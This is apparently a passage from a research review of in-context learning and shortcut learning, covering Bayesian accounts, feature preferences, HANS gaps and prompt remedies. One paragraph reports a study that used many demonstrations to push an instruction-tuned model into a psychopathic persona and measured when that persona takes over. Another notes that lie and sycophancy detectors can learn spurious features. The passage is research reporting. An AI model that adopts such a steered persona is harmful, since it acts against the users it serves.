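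Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning works in roughly this way. In their account, each pretraining document has a hidden concept that shapes its text. Short biographies, for instance, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model has to work out the concept to predict the next word well, and it can do the same with a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Formally, the model averages its predictions over the concepts it learned in pretraining, weighting each by its probability given the prompt:

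$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

Xie and colleagues studied simplified documents in which each word depends on a hidden state that changes from one word to the next. They proved that the model's error falls to the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries enough information separating the right concept from every other to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's unnatural format. They also pretrained small models on synthetic text of this kind. The models learned from prompts, but failed when their pretraining data contained only one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from that data.

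When the demonstrations' labels fit two rules, they give the model little or no information about which one is intended, so the theorem does not guarantee that the model will find the intended rule. The theorem also applies to test inputs drawn in the same way as the demonstrations. The shortcut and the intended rule agree on those inputs, so a model that uses the shortcut can still reach the lowest possible error. The theorem therefore does not determine what the model will do on HANS.

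Xie and colleagues treat the whole text of a demonstration as evidence, not only its label, so a prompt full of film reviews might suggest sentiment even without labels. This complicates the worked example, because the likelihood ratio of a real ambiguous prompt need not be exactly 1.

### Examples that identify the rule

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, compared ambiguous and identifying examples using arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 16, where results wrap around after 16. The possible tasks were addition, subtraction and multiplication. All three give 0 when both inputs are 0, so that example provides no evidence about the task. The researchers mixed it with identifying examples, whose inputs give different answers under the three tasks, and trained small networks to infer the task. When every example was identifying, the average error fell from 50% with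 one example to 0.3% with 64. When only a quarter were identifying, it fell from 66% to 5%.

They also prompted two Qwen models, with 235 billion and 30 billion weights, to name the sport associated with a country or the person associated with a company, such as its founder. One set of demonstrations fit several plausible rules, while the other made the intended rule clearer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the same test questions.

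| Task and model | 2 ambiguous | 8 ambiguous | 2 identifying | 8 identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 235B | 26.5 | 20.2 | 42.1 | 60.2 |
| Sports, 30B | 12.2 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 55.9 |
| People, 235B | 71.3 | 64.8 | 94.0 | 84.5 |
| People, 30B | 73.5 | 82.0 | 90.8 | 99.0 |

On the sports task, six more ambiguous demonstrations made little difference or lowered accuracy, while six more identifying ones raised it by 18 and 38 points. On the people task, however, the smaller model improved with more ambiguous demonstrations, and the larger one got worse even with identifying ones, which the Bayesian account does not predict. Tong and colleagues measured only how often the models gave the intended answer, so the errors may not come from one particular competing rule.

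### Where real models depart from Bayes' rule

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides the error of in-context learning into the model's departure from the best Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that even this predictor would have. The worked example assumes that the first part is zero, but in real models it is not.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models of up to 12 billion parameters a sequence of flips of a biased coin and measured the probability the models assigned to heads on the next flip. The researchers could calculate the correct probability for this task. The models initially favoured heads but moved towards the correct probability as the sequence grew, and most of their remaining error came from that initial preference. They also gave recent flips more weight than older ones. When the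 prompt simply stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated bias was.

Evidence can also add up more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of a persona it would not normally adopt, such as a psychopathic one. They fitted its answers with

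$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the log of the prior odds for the persona, $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. Under the simple account, $\alpha$ would be 0 and each demonstration would count equally. A positive $\alpha$ means each demonstration adds less than the last. With this adjustment and a further term for direct changes to the model's internal activity, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. The persona had little effect at first, then quickly became dominant once the evidence began to outweigh the prior.

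Such discounting would make a shortcut harder to dislodge. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 in the worked example, two counterexamples would leave odds of about 0.9 to 1 instead of 0.25 to 1, and the learner would be almost undecided.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues that it is not. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not change on average after it generates extra examples itself, because those examples give it no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed this test in some settings, mostly when they generated long sequences. On WinoBias, GPT-3's reliance on stereotypes changed with the order of the demonstrations, which violates a related requirement.

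Models also have trouble when the examples contradict each other. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes models that had to infer an arithmetic operation from worked examples, one of which was corrupted. A Bayesian learner that expects occasional errors would choose the operation that fits most of the examples. The models' internal activity contained traces of both the correct and the misleading operation, and the researchers suspect that the models sometimes failed to settle on the correct one.

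These findings rule out using the formula to calculate how many counterexamples a given model needs. The point about ambiguity still holds because it doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. If two rules give every demonstration the same label, no method of learning from the labels can tell them apart.

### Measuring the preferences of GPT-3

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) directly measured which features models prefer. In one of their prompts, every review labelled 1 was positive and about a film, and every review labelled 0 was negative and about a restaurant. The label the model then gives a positive restaurant review shows whether it is sorting by sentiment or by topic.

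The researchers used the same design for four tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, spotting toxic comments, natural language inference with MNLI, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each task, they paired the intended feature with alternatives such as length, punctuation, topic and word overlap. Each prompt had 16 ambiguous demonstrations in random order, eight with each label, and the labels "0" and "1" gave no hint about the task. The test set had 1,200 items for which the two rules lead to different labels. They averaged results over three sets of demonstrations and corrected for any overall bias towards one label.

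Their measure, $h$-accuracy, is the share of test items on which the model's answer $f(x)$ matches the answer $h(x)$ given by a particular rule:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Because the rules always disagree and there are only two labels, the accuracies for the two rules add up to 100%. A score of 80% for sentiment means 20% for topic, and 50% means no overall preference.

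Si, Friedman and colleagues tested two GPT-3 models, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Both strongly preferred sentiment to alternatives such as length or final punctuation. So the models do not always choose the feature that is easiest to describe, since a program could detect an exclamation mark far more easily than sentiment. Neither model had a clear preference on toxic comments.

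On the two tasks that involve pairs of texts, the base model tended to follow the shallow features, while the instruction-tuned model followed the intended feature. The table shows how often each model followed the alternative feature on MNLI, in per cent.

| Alternative to entailment | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Genre: government or fiction | 87.9 | 28.7 |
| Genre: government or telephone | 89.1 | 39.5 |
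| Word overlap | 69.5 | 39.2 |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3 | 27.3 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9 | 34.7 |

When the demonstrations fit both overlap and entailment, the base model followed overlap on about seven items in ten. At least for this model and shortcut, that contradicts premise 3, that the pretrained model does not favour the shortcut.

However, a low score for entailment might reflect a lack of ability. A model that cannot judge entailment will follow whatever else predicts the labels, even if it has no bias toward overlap. The base model's results with clearer prompts suggest that this was part of the reason for the low score.

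The instruction-tuned model may prefer entailment because its instruction tuning included similar tasks, as the researchers point out. The two models also differed in their pretraining data, which could also explain the preference.

### Can a better prompt correct the preference?

Si, Friedman and colleagues tried four ways to steer the models towards a chosen feature:

- Label words: replace "0" and "1" with words that describe the feature, such as "negative" and "positive" for sentiment or "short" and "long" for length.
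- Instruction: state at the start of the prompt which feature to use.
- Explanation: add a fixed sentence to each demonstration giving the reason for its label, for example that the review ends with an exclamation mark.
- Counterexamples: replace half of the demonstrations with ones that fit only the chosen feature.

The table shows average accuracy for the chosen feature with the original prompt and the percentage points each remedy added. The averages for the intended feature leave out sentiment, which both models already preferred.

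| | Base, towards intended | Tuned, towards intended | Base, towards alternative | Tuned, towards alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Counterexamples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions helped the tuned model, which reached 71% on the intended features with an instruction. They did almost nothing for the base model, much as stating the bias of a coin did little for models without instruction tuning. The base model reached only 54% with the best remedy. With eight counterexamples it reached 52%, close to guessing, which suggests that it could hardly use the intended features.

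In the Bayesian account, label words and instructions are also evidence about the rule. The labels "short" and "long" are much more probable if the rule concerns length, so they can help distinguish between two rules even when every demonstration fits both. This may explain why they sometimes worked better than counterexamples.

Counterexamples had much less effect than the worked example would predict. Eight of them should divide the odds by $9^8$, or about 43 million, but after seeing eight, the tuned model followed the alternative feature on only 52% of items. A very strong prior preference or heavy discounting of the evidence could explain this. The results for individual features on MNLI suggest another explanation. The table shows the percentage of items on which the tuned model followed each alternative feature when the prompt was meant to steer it toward that feature.

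| Chosen feature | Original prompt | Label words | Instruction | Explanation | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: government or fiction | 28.7 | 95.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Length of the hypothesis | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 34.7 | 33.8 | 63.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Word overlap | 39.2 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

Label words alone got the model to sort by genre almost perfectly, but nothing got it much above 50% on length. Its initial preferences can't explain this difference, because it preferred entailment to genre about as strongly as it preferred entailment to length. The model probably had trouble comparing the lengths of two sentences or checking whether one reuses the other's words, at least in a way it could apply to new pairs. Xie and colleagues' theory assumes that the model learned the right concept in pretraining. If it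 didn't learn a usable version of the rule, the rule's prior probability is effectively zero, and no number of demonstrations will help.

This resistance is useful when the model already prefers the intended feature, because a careless prompt is then unlikely to make it rely on word overlap. It is a problem when the model prefers the wrong feature.

The way a prompt states a rule also matters in newer models. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) tested 550 mathematical problems in which two parts of the prompt called for different functions. The models consistently favoured a formal statement of the function, or a close paraphrase of it in words, over an ordinary description or a set of input-output examples. The influence of examples varied by model and type of function. A precisely worded rule may therefore correct a wrong preference better than a few more examples, if the user knows which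 rule to write.

### Simpler rules

GPT-4 tends to choose the simpler of two rules, at least when the rules are purely logical. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave it examples of Boolean functions, which turn a string of binary values into a single binary value. When the examples fit both a simple function and a more complex one, GPT-4 followed the simple function on inputs where the two give different outputs. When the examples fit only the complex function, it followed that one.

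We would expect both results from a Bayesian learner whose prior favours simple rules. Such a prior often helps, but it can mislead a model on entailment, because "same words, therefore entailed" is a simpler rule than the correct one. However, models prefer sentiment to punctuation even though sentiment is harder to define, so the length of a rule's description is not the only factor. Pretraining may make sentiment easy for them to use.

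Better models still have some biases. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 leans towards "entailment" on MNLI pairs whose sentences are very similar in meaning, even with equal numbers of each label.

### Ranking features by strength

If feature preferences are stable, researchers should be able to rank features and predict which of two a model will learn. In 2026, researchers tried this with 37 features of short passages, using Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. In one case, they fine-tuned the model on Spanish passages with computer code and English passages without it. When they then tested it on English passages with code and Spanish passages without it, the model sorted them by language.

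They repeated this for 663 pairs of features, training on each pair in both possible combinations. They then gave each feature a number, its "feature strength", chosen so that the difference between two strengths predicts how firmly the model follows one feature over the other. Chess ratings work the same way. For pairs left out of the calculation, the strengths predicted which feature would win in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity while the model stays fixed.

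The strongest features included language and the replacement of letters with digits throughout a passage. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn some other feature that happened to accompany lies in its training data. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, all of these features were stronger in fine-tuning, but only harmful advice became much stronger.

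The rankings from fine-tuning and probing matched only partly, with a correlation of 0.63. Prompting with correlated examples gave a ranking that matched fine-tuning's about as well, which suggests that a feature's advantage is not specific to one way of learning. But the prompting comparison covered only 32 pairs, and a model of this size can barely classify passages from a prompt. Its preferences when prompted were about a sixth as large as after fine-tuning.

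Naming the intended feature in the fine-tuning prompt usually moved the model towards it, but hardly affected the probes. Counterexamples also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data, as the Bayesian account predicts. The researchers also added a group of passages that broke the correlation, such as Spanish passages without code, labelled according to the weaker feature. The model then handled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the gap in strength between the two features was very large, mostly when the intended feature was a behaviour such as lying.

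An AI system carried out most of this work, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

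## Shortcuts that prompted models bring from pretraining

Premise 3 of the argument for prompting is that the pretrained model does not itself favour the shortcut. The base version of GPT-3 is a counterexample, since it relied more on word overlap than on entailment when its demonstrations fit both. Many other prompted models also wrongly predict entailment on HANS, though usually less often than fine-tuned BERT does. It is harder to show that pretraining causes these errors, because instruction tuning and demonstrations can also cause them.

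### Two rules of grammar

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families on two grammatical tasks. Each prompt had up to eight demonstrations, all fitting both a rule about sentence structure and a rule about word position.

In question formation, the model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question, so "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becomes "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" Moving either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary to the front gives the right answer here. The two rules give different answers for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the first auxiliary, "have", is in the relative clause.

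In tense reinflection, the model changes past-tense verbs to the present. The nouns in each demonstration are either all singular or all plural, so the demonstrations fit both subject agreement and agreement with the nearest noun. In "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras", subject agreement gives "entertains", while agreement with the nearest noun gives "entertain".

Each task had 100 test sentences like the demonstrations and 100 where only the structural rule works. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not learn the tasks well. The other eight models did, but their accuracy on the second set varied widely. On tense reinflection, all the models followed sentence structure more often than not, and most of their errors came from making the verb agree with a nearby noun.

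The errors in question formation are better evidence about premise 3. Models typically moved whichever auxiliary lacked "not", wherever it was in the sentence. Half of the verbs in the demonstrations were negative, which contradicted this rule, so the models' preference for it must have come from earlier training. Mueller and colleagues suggest that affirmative verbs are more common in text, especially at the start of a question.

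### Code mattered more than size

Model size explained little of the variation. The researchers estimated that GPT-3 was as large as two GPT-3.5 models that generalized better. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, did better than PaLM, with 540 billion. On average, models with more code in their pretraining data generalized better, and code-davinci-002 did better than every other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 model. One possible reason is that code, like sentences, has a nested structure.

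These comparisons don't isolate the effect of code. CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code, but the version tested was also smaller than the Llama 2 model and had been instruction-tuned. OpenAI had not published the size or training data of several of its models. Text-davinci-003 generalized worse than similar models, and Mueller and colleagues suspect the cause is its training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. They call that finding preliminary.

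In further tests, the demonstrations included chain-of-thought reasoning, either in words or as Python code that named the parts of each sentence. In question formation, this tended to raise accuracy only on sentences like those in the demonstrations. With the code version, code-davinci-002 relied partly on the meaning of variable names such as "main_subject". Its accuracy fell from 97% to 76% when nonsense words replaced those names, while GPT-4's fell only from 97% to 96%.

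### HANS with eight demonstrations

Mueller and colleagues then gave the same models eight MNLI demonstrations and tested them on 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each label in each of the three sections. The question in the prompt was whether the hypothesis was "definitely true". The table gives accuracy in per cent and the shortcut gap in points. The last column is the gap when each demonstration also described the grammar of its sentences in words.

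| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Shortcut gap | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 56 | 82 | −26 | 97 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 | 81 | 11 | 38 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 | 91 | −19 | 40 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 | 70 | 27 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 39 | 43 | −1 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 33 | 39 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 38 | 44 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 61 | 54 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 26 | 47 |
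| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 20 | −11 |

Eight of the ten models had a positive gap without reasoning. All ten still did much better on average on the non-entailments than fine-tuned BERT, which again scored no more than 10% on any section in *UNMASK* (2026). Training on code gave no clear advantage this time, since CodeLlama and Llama 2 did about equally well on the non-entailments.

Most of the errors were on hypotheses that appear intact inside the premise. Few came from lexical overlap, the rule behind the example of the president and the doctor. GPT-4 got 94% of the non-entailments right in the lexical overlap section, but only 48% in the subsequence section and 49% in the constituent section. PaLM scored 97%, 57% and 27% on the same three sections.

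The size of a gap also depends on the prompt. Si and colleagues found a 22-point gap for code-davinci-002 with sixteen MNLI demonstrations, twice the 11 points here, but the two studies worded their prompts differently and used different numbers of demonstrations.

Written reasoning widened the gap in seven of the ten models. It lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy on non-entailments from 81% to 59%. It narrowed Flan-PaLM's gap slightly and reversed CodeLlama's, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy with it was below 10% on both labels. The style of reasoning may be partly responsible. In one demonstration, the answer "Yes" follows a statement that the two sentences share an agent, an object and a verb, which could encourage a model to treat matching words as a reason for entailment.

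### Where a gap could come from

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* calls shortcuts that a model picks up from its demonstrations "acquired" and those it already had "instinctive". It traces the instinctive ones to pretraining and instruction tuning. A gap on HANS could therefore come from the demonstrations, pretraining, or instruction tuning, and a different comparison isolates each source.

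- Demonstrations: keep the model fixed and vary or remove them.
- Instruction tuning: compare one model before and after tuning, ideally with and without MNLI among the tuning tasks.
- Pretraining text: test a model that has had no later tuning, with demonstrations that do not favour the shortcut. A stronger test is to pretrain models on different text and compare them.

Each comparison also has to rule out a general preference for "Yes" or "No".

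### Changing only the demonstrations

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 3,000 pairs from each section of HANS. It compared prompts with no demonstrations, three random MNLI demonstrations, and three that included an analysis written by GPT-4. The table gives shortcut gaps in points, calculated from the paper's accuracies and averaged over the three sections.

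| Model | No demonstrations | Three from MNLI | Three with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Gemini-Pro | 18 | 42 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 70 | 35 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33 | 3 | 33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 82 | 68 | 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 | 97 | 22 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 52 | 100 | 78 |
| Mistral 7B | −28 | 13 | 42 |

Seven of the eight models had a positive gap with no examples in the prompt, so examples can't be the only source of the gap. But adding three examples widened the gap in four of those seven and turned Mistral's from negative to positive. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models picked up biases from the examples.

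GPT-3.5 Turbo's results allow another explanation. Without demonstrations, it chose "neutral" too often on ordinary MNLI pairs, and "neutral" counts as non-entailment on HANS. This preference for "neutral" could have hidden a reliance on overlap, which became visible when the demonstrations corrected the preference.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap on HANS fell from 70 points to 23 when Yuan and colleagues took its demonstrations from the shortcut datasets instead of MNLI. They say these results are still worse than with no demonstrations, and conclude that shortcuts from pretraining outweighed the benefit of the examples. Their figures mostly contradict this. Average accuracy on HANS was 72% with these demonstrations and 63% with none, and accuracy fell only on the non-entailments in the subsequence and constituent sections, and only slightly.

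Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts. This holds for Llama 2 with three MNLI demonstrations, where the gap grows with each increase in model size. It does not hold without demonstrations, where the middle-sized model has by far the widest gap.

Reasoning gave better results in this study than in Mueller and colleagues', narrowing the gap in five of the eight models when the prompt had demonstrations. The two studies used different kinds of reasoning. GPT-4's analyses explained the answers, while Mueller and colleagues' demonstrations labelled parts of speech and sentence roles. A narrower gap didn't always come with higher accuracy, however. When Llama 2 13B was asked to reason without demonstrations, its gap fell from 82 points to about −2, but its average accuracy on HANS stayed at about 57%.

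### Before and after instruction tuning

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, attribute shortcut learning to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used 1,000 HANS pairs, half of them entailments, to compare models with and without such training. Mueller and colleagues' models allow two more before-and-after comparisons. The table gives average accuracy on HANS in per cent and the shortcut gap in points, with "none" where Sun and colleagues report no fall in accuracy from entailments to non-entailments.

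| Models | Demonstrations | Accuracy | Shortcut gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B → Alpaca-7B | 16 from HANS | 56.7 → 49.6 | 1 → 40 |
| T5-XXL → Flan-T5-XXL | None | 69.5 → 72.6 | none → 55 |
| GPT-3 davinci → ChatGPT | 16 from HANS | 63.0 → 75.4 | none → 16 |
| PaLM → Flan-PaLM | 8 from MNLI | 79.0 → 69.3 | 38 → 61 |
| code-davinci-002 → text-davinci-002 | 8 from MNLI | 86.5 → 81.2 | 11 → −19 |

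Some of these comparisons are weak. LLaMA-7B performed close to chance, so its lack of a gap doesn't show that it lacked the shortcut. Alpaca's gap with 50% accuracy could come from answering "Yes" too often. ChatGPT differs from the original GPT-3 in more than its tuning. The T5 pair is more informative because T5-XXL had some ability on HANS and no gap before the extra training.

The last pair contradicts the claim that instruction tuning generally makes the problem worse. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by tuning code-davinci-002, and this moved the gap 30 points the other way. The effect probably depends on the tuning data. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, the 2021 paper that introduced the Flan method, includes MNLI among its inference tasks. Flan-PaLM uses the same method, so it probably trained on MNLI too and may have learned the shortcut there.

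PaLM had a gap of 38 points without any instruction tuning. It was accurate on lexical overlap and poor on constituents, so it wasn't just answering "Yes" to everything. The eight MNLI demonstrations may have contributed to the gap, but most of them would not have shown the full-overlap pattern. The gap is good evidence against premise 3, although the same test with no demonstrations, or with balanced ones, would give stronger evidence.

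### Shortcuts tied to a familiar task

Sun and colleagues propose that a tuned model memorizes a link between a task, a feature and a label. A prompt that looks like natural language inference would then trigger the memorized association between shared words and "Yes". To test this, they removed the task description from ChatGPT's prompt, replaced "Yes" and "No" with arbitrary labels such as "A4" and "B6", or did both.

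With 64 demonstrations from HANS, a task description and ordinary labels, ChatGPT was right 76.2% of the time and had a gap of 24.8 points. With no description and arbitrary labels, its accuracy was almost the same, at 76.1%, but the gap was only 0.5 points. The model had evidently learned enough from the demonstrations to avoid the shortcut, but it still used the shortcut when the task looked familiar. This happened even though the demonstrations included many pairs with high overlap but no entailment.

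This supports a memorized shortcut, but changing the label from "Yes" to "A4" could also remove a preference for the word "Yes". A third result is slight evidence against that alternative. With ordinary labels and no task description, 64 demonstrations reduced the gap to 2.4 points, so the word "Yes" alone was not enough to produce a large gap.

Removing familiar cues lowers accuracy when demonstrations are few. With eight demonstrations, a prompt with arbitrary labels and no task description gave 62.4% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for the ordinary prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore described the task in the first demonstration only and used arbitrary labels throughout. With four demonstrations, this prompt gave 73.7% accuracy and no gap. Adding an instruction to consider meaning and not focus on word overlap helped little further.

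### Judging a conclusion by whether it is already known

The clearest evidence that pretraining itself produces a shortcut concerns remembered facts. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked whether models judge entailment partly by whether the hypothesis is already "attested", meaning supported by something in their training text. The experiment had three steps:

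1. Ask the model whether the hypothesis alone is true, false or unknown, and count "true" as attested.
2. Replace the premise with a random one about the same people or things. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail that he is a politician from Texas.
3. Compare how often the model still answers "entailment" for attested hypotheses and for the rest.

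LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to say that a random premise entailed the hypothesis when the hypothesis was attested. A manual check found that about 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, so not all of these answers were wrong. Instruction tuning can't be the source of the difference, because LLaMA and PaLM had received no tuning after pretraining. The four demonstrations can't explain it either, because they were the same for attested and unattested hypotheses.

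Names seem to help models retrieve what they memorized in pretraining. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if both sentences name another place and another food. Yet when McKenna and colleagues swapped the names for other common ones, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognized fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. Telling the models to ignore what they knew made little difference.

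The researchers found a second bias, based on word frequency. Specific terms are usually rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore guess that a premise with a rarer verb entails a hypothesis with a more common one. With names masked and premises chosen at random, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the frequencies fit this pattern.

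Both biases can make a model look better than it is. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on ordinary pairs where attestation pointed to the right label and 10.8 where it pointed to the wrong one. PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5 on the same two groups. These figures contradict premise 3 for attestation, but they don't explain the gaps on HANS, because a model is unlikely to remember whether an unnamed doctor advised an unnamed president.

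### When the topic of the demonstrations matters

Prior knowledge can also affect how a model interprets its demonstrations. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-J sort news articles into world, sports, business and technology. They wrote several prompts with the same labels in the same order, but chose articles with a different overall theme for each. For instance, one prompt's "world" example was about an investment conference in Vietnam.

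With business-related demonstrations, the model gave "business" an average probability of 34% on a test set where each label was correct for a quarter of the examples. With sports-related demonstrations, the probability of "business" fell to 28% and that of "sports" rose from 25% to 30%. Jang and colleagues call this the "demonstration shortcut" because the model relies on what it already associates with the texts and too little on how the prompt labels them. Unlike the overlap shortcut, it depends on both the prompt, which supplies the texts, and pretraining, which supplies their associations.

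Their remedy estimates these associations and divides them out. For each of the $K$ demonstrations, the model predicts a label using the other demonstrations as its prompt, once with the text intact ($P_i$) and once with its words shuffled ($P_{R(i)}$). The final answer is the label $y$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{P(y \mid \text{test input}, \text{demonstrations})}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\lambda P_i(y) + (1-\lambda)P_{R(i)}(y)\right)}$$

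where $\lambda$, usually 0.5, balances the two estimates. Suppose the model gives "business" a probability of 0.30 and "technology" 0.25, but the prompt's associations alone give them 0.34 and 0.19. The ratios are about 0.9 and 1.3, so the answer changes to "technology". Across 27 datasets, this raised GPT-J's average F1 from 0.48 to 0.60. It also helped when arbitrary numbers replaced the labels, from 0.40 to 0.49, which suggests that the model had learned more from its demonstrations than its original answers showed.

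### Negation, position and style

Three of the six shortcuts in Yuan and colleagues' test suite come from HANS. The other three tests alter 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs in ways that should not change the answer. One adds a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, because negation often appears in MNLI pairs labeled "contradiction". Another repeats a phrase such as "red is red" at the start or end of a sentence, and the last rewrites the premise in biblical English.

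With no demonstrations, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% on the original pairs to 54.3% with added negation, 67.4% with repeated phrases and 70.0% with biblical style. It also answered "contradiction" more often with added negation, as a model using the shortcut would. But strange additions can confuse a model in other ways, and the repeated phrases lowered accuracy by 18 points even though they contain no negation. The style test has a similar problem, because an automatic rewrite can change the meaning. These results show that the models are fragile, but they are less clear evidence of a shortcut than the HANS results.

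### Models from 2025 and 2026

Published HANS results with separate scores for the two labels appear to stop at models from 2024, so it is not known whether today's best models still have the gaps seen in older ones. Llama 3 still had them in Yuan and colleagues' tests with no demonstrations. The gap was 43 points for the 70-billion-parameter version, which got only 11.1% of the constituent non-entailments right, and 25 points for the 8-billion version.

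In 2025, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reported that GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS with no demonstrations. The researchers then added a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, which made GPT-4o reject entailment more often, and its accuracy on HANS rose to 87%. This suggests that it had been accepting too many false entailments, although the original HANS score does not show which label caused the errors.

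In the most recent study, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested a different shortcut. They removed all the nouns from inference datasets and measured how much of eight prompted models' above-chance accuracy remained. People often can't label the pairs without nouns, but a model can still use cues such as a negation in the hypothesis. The seven models that answered directly, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, which annotators wrote to fool earlier models.

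A model might do well on MNLI pairs with words removed because it memorized the originals, so the researchers wrote 368 new pairs using text from after 1 September 2026. Some followed MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. This advantage reversed when the researchers removed the function words that carry the cues, such as "not".

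*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes cues in the hypothesis to labelled datasets and the attestation bias to pretraining. The new results suggest that models can also learn to use hypothesis cues in pretraining. The two OLMo 3 models, both base versions, kept 68% and 70% on MNLI with no demonstrations. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of the previous version, OLMo 2, and found that long MNLI hypotheses rarely appeared in it. Negation and contradiction are also often connected in ordinary language, so a model would not need MNLI to learn that connection.

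This is weaker evidence of shortcut learning than a gap on HANS. A model that uses "not" when the nouns are missing is making a reasonable guess, and it may ignore the cue when it can read the whole sentence. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, also departed from the pattern. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This could mean that reasoning reduces reliance on such cues, but the researchers tested Grok 4.7 on only 400 pairs per dataset.

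## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search OLMo 2's pretraining data for MNLI hypotheses because that data is public. Most commercial developers don't allow such a check. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. They averaged 41 out of 100 and scored poorly on training data in particular. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*), but a summary is unlikely to reveal how often word overlap between two sentences coincides with entailment.

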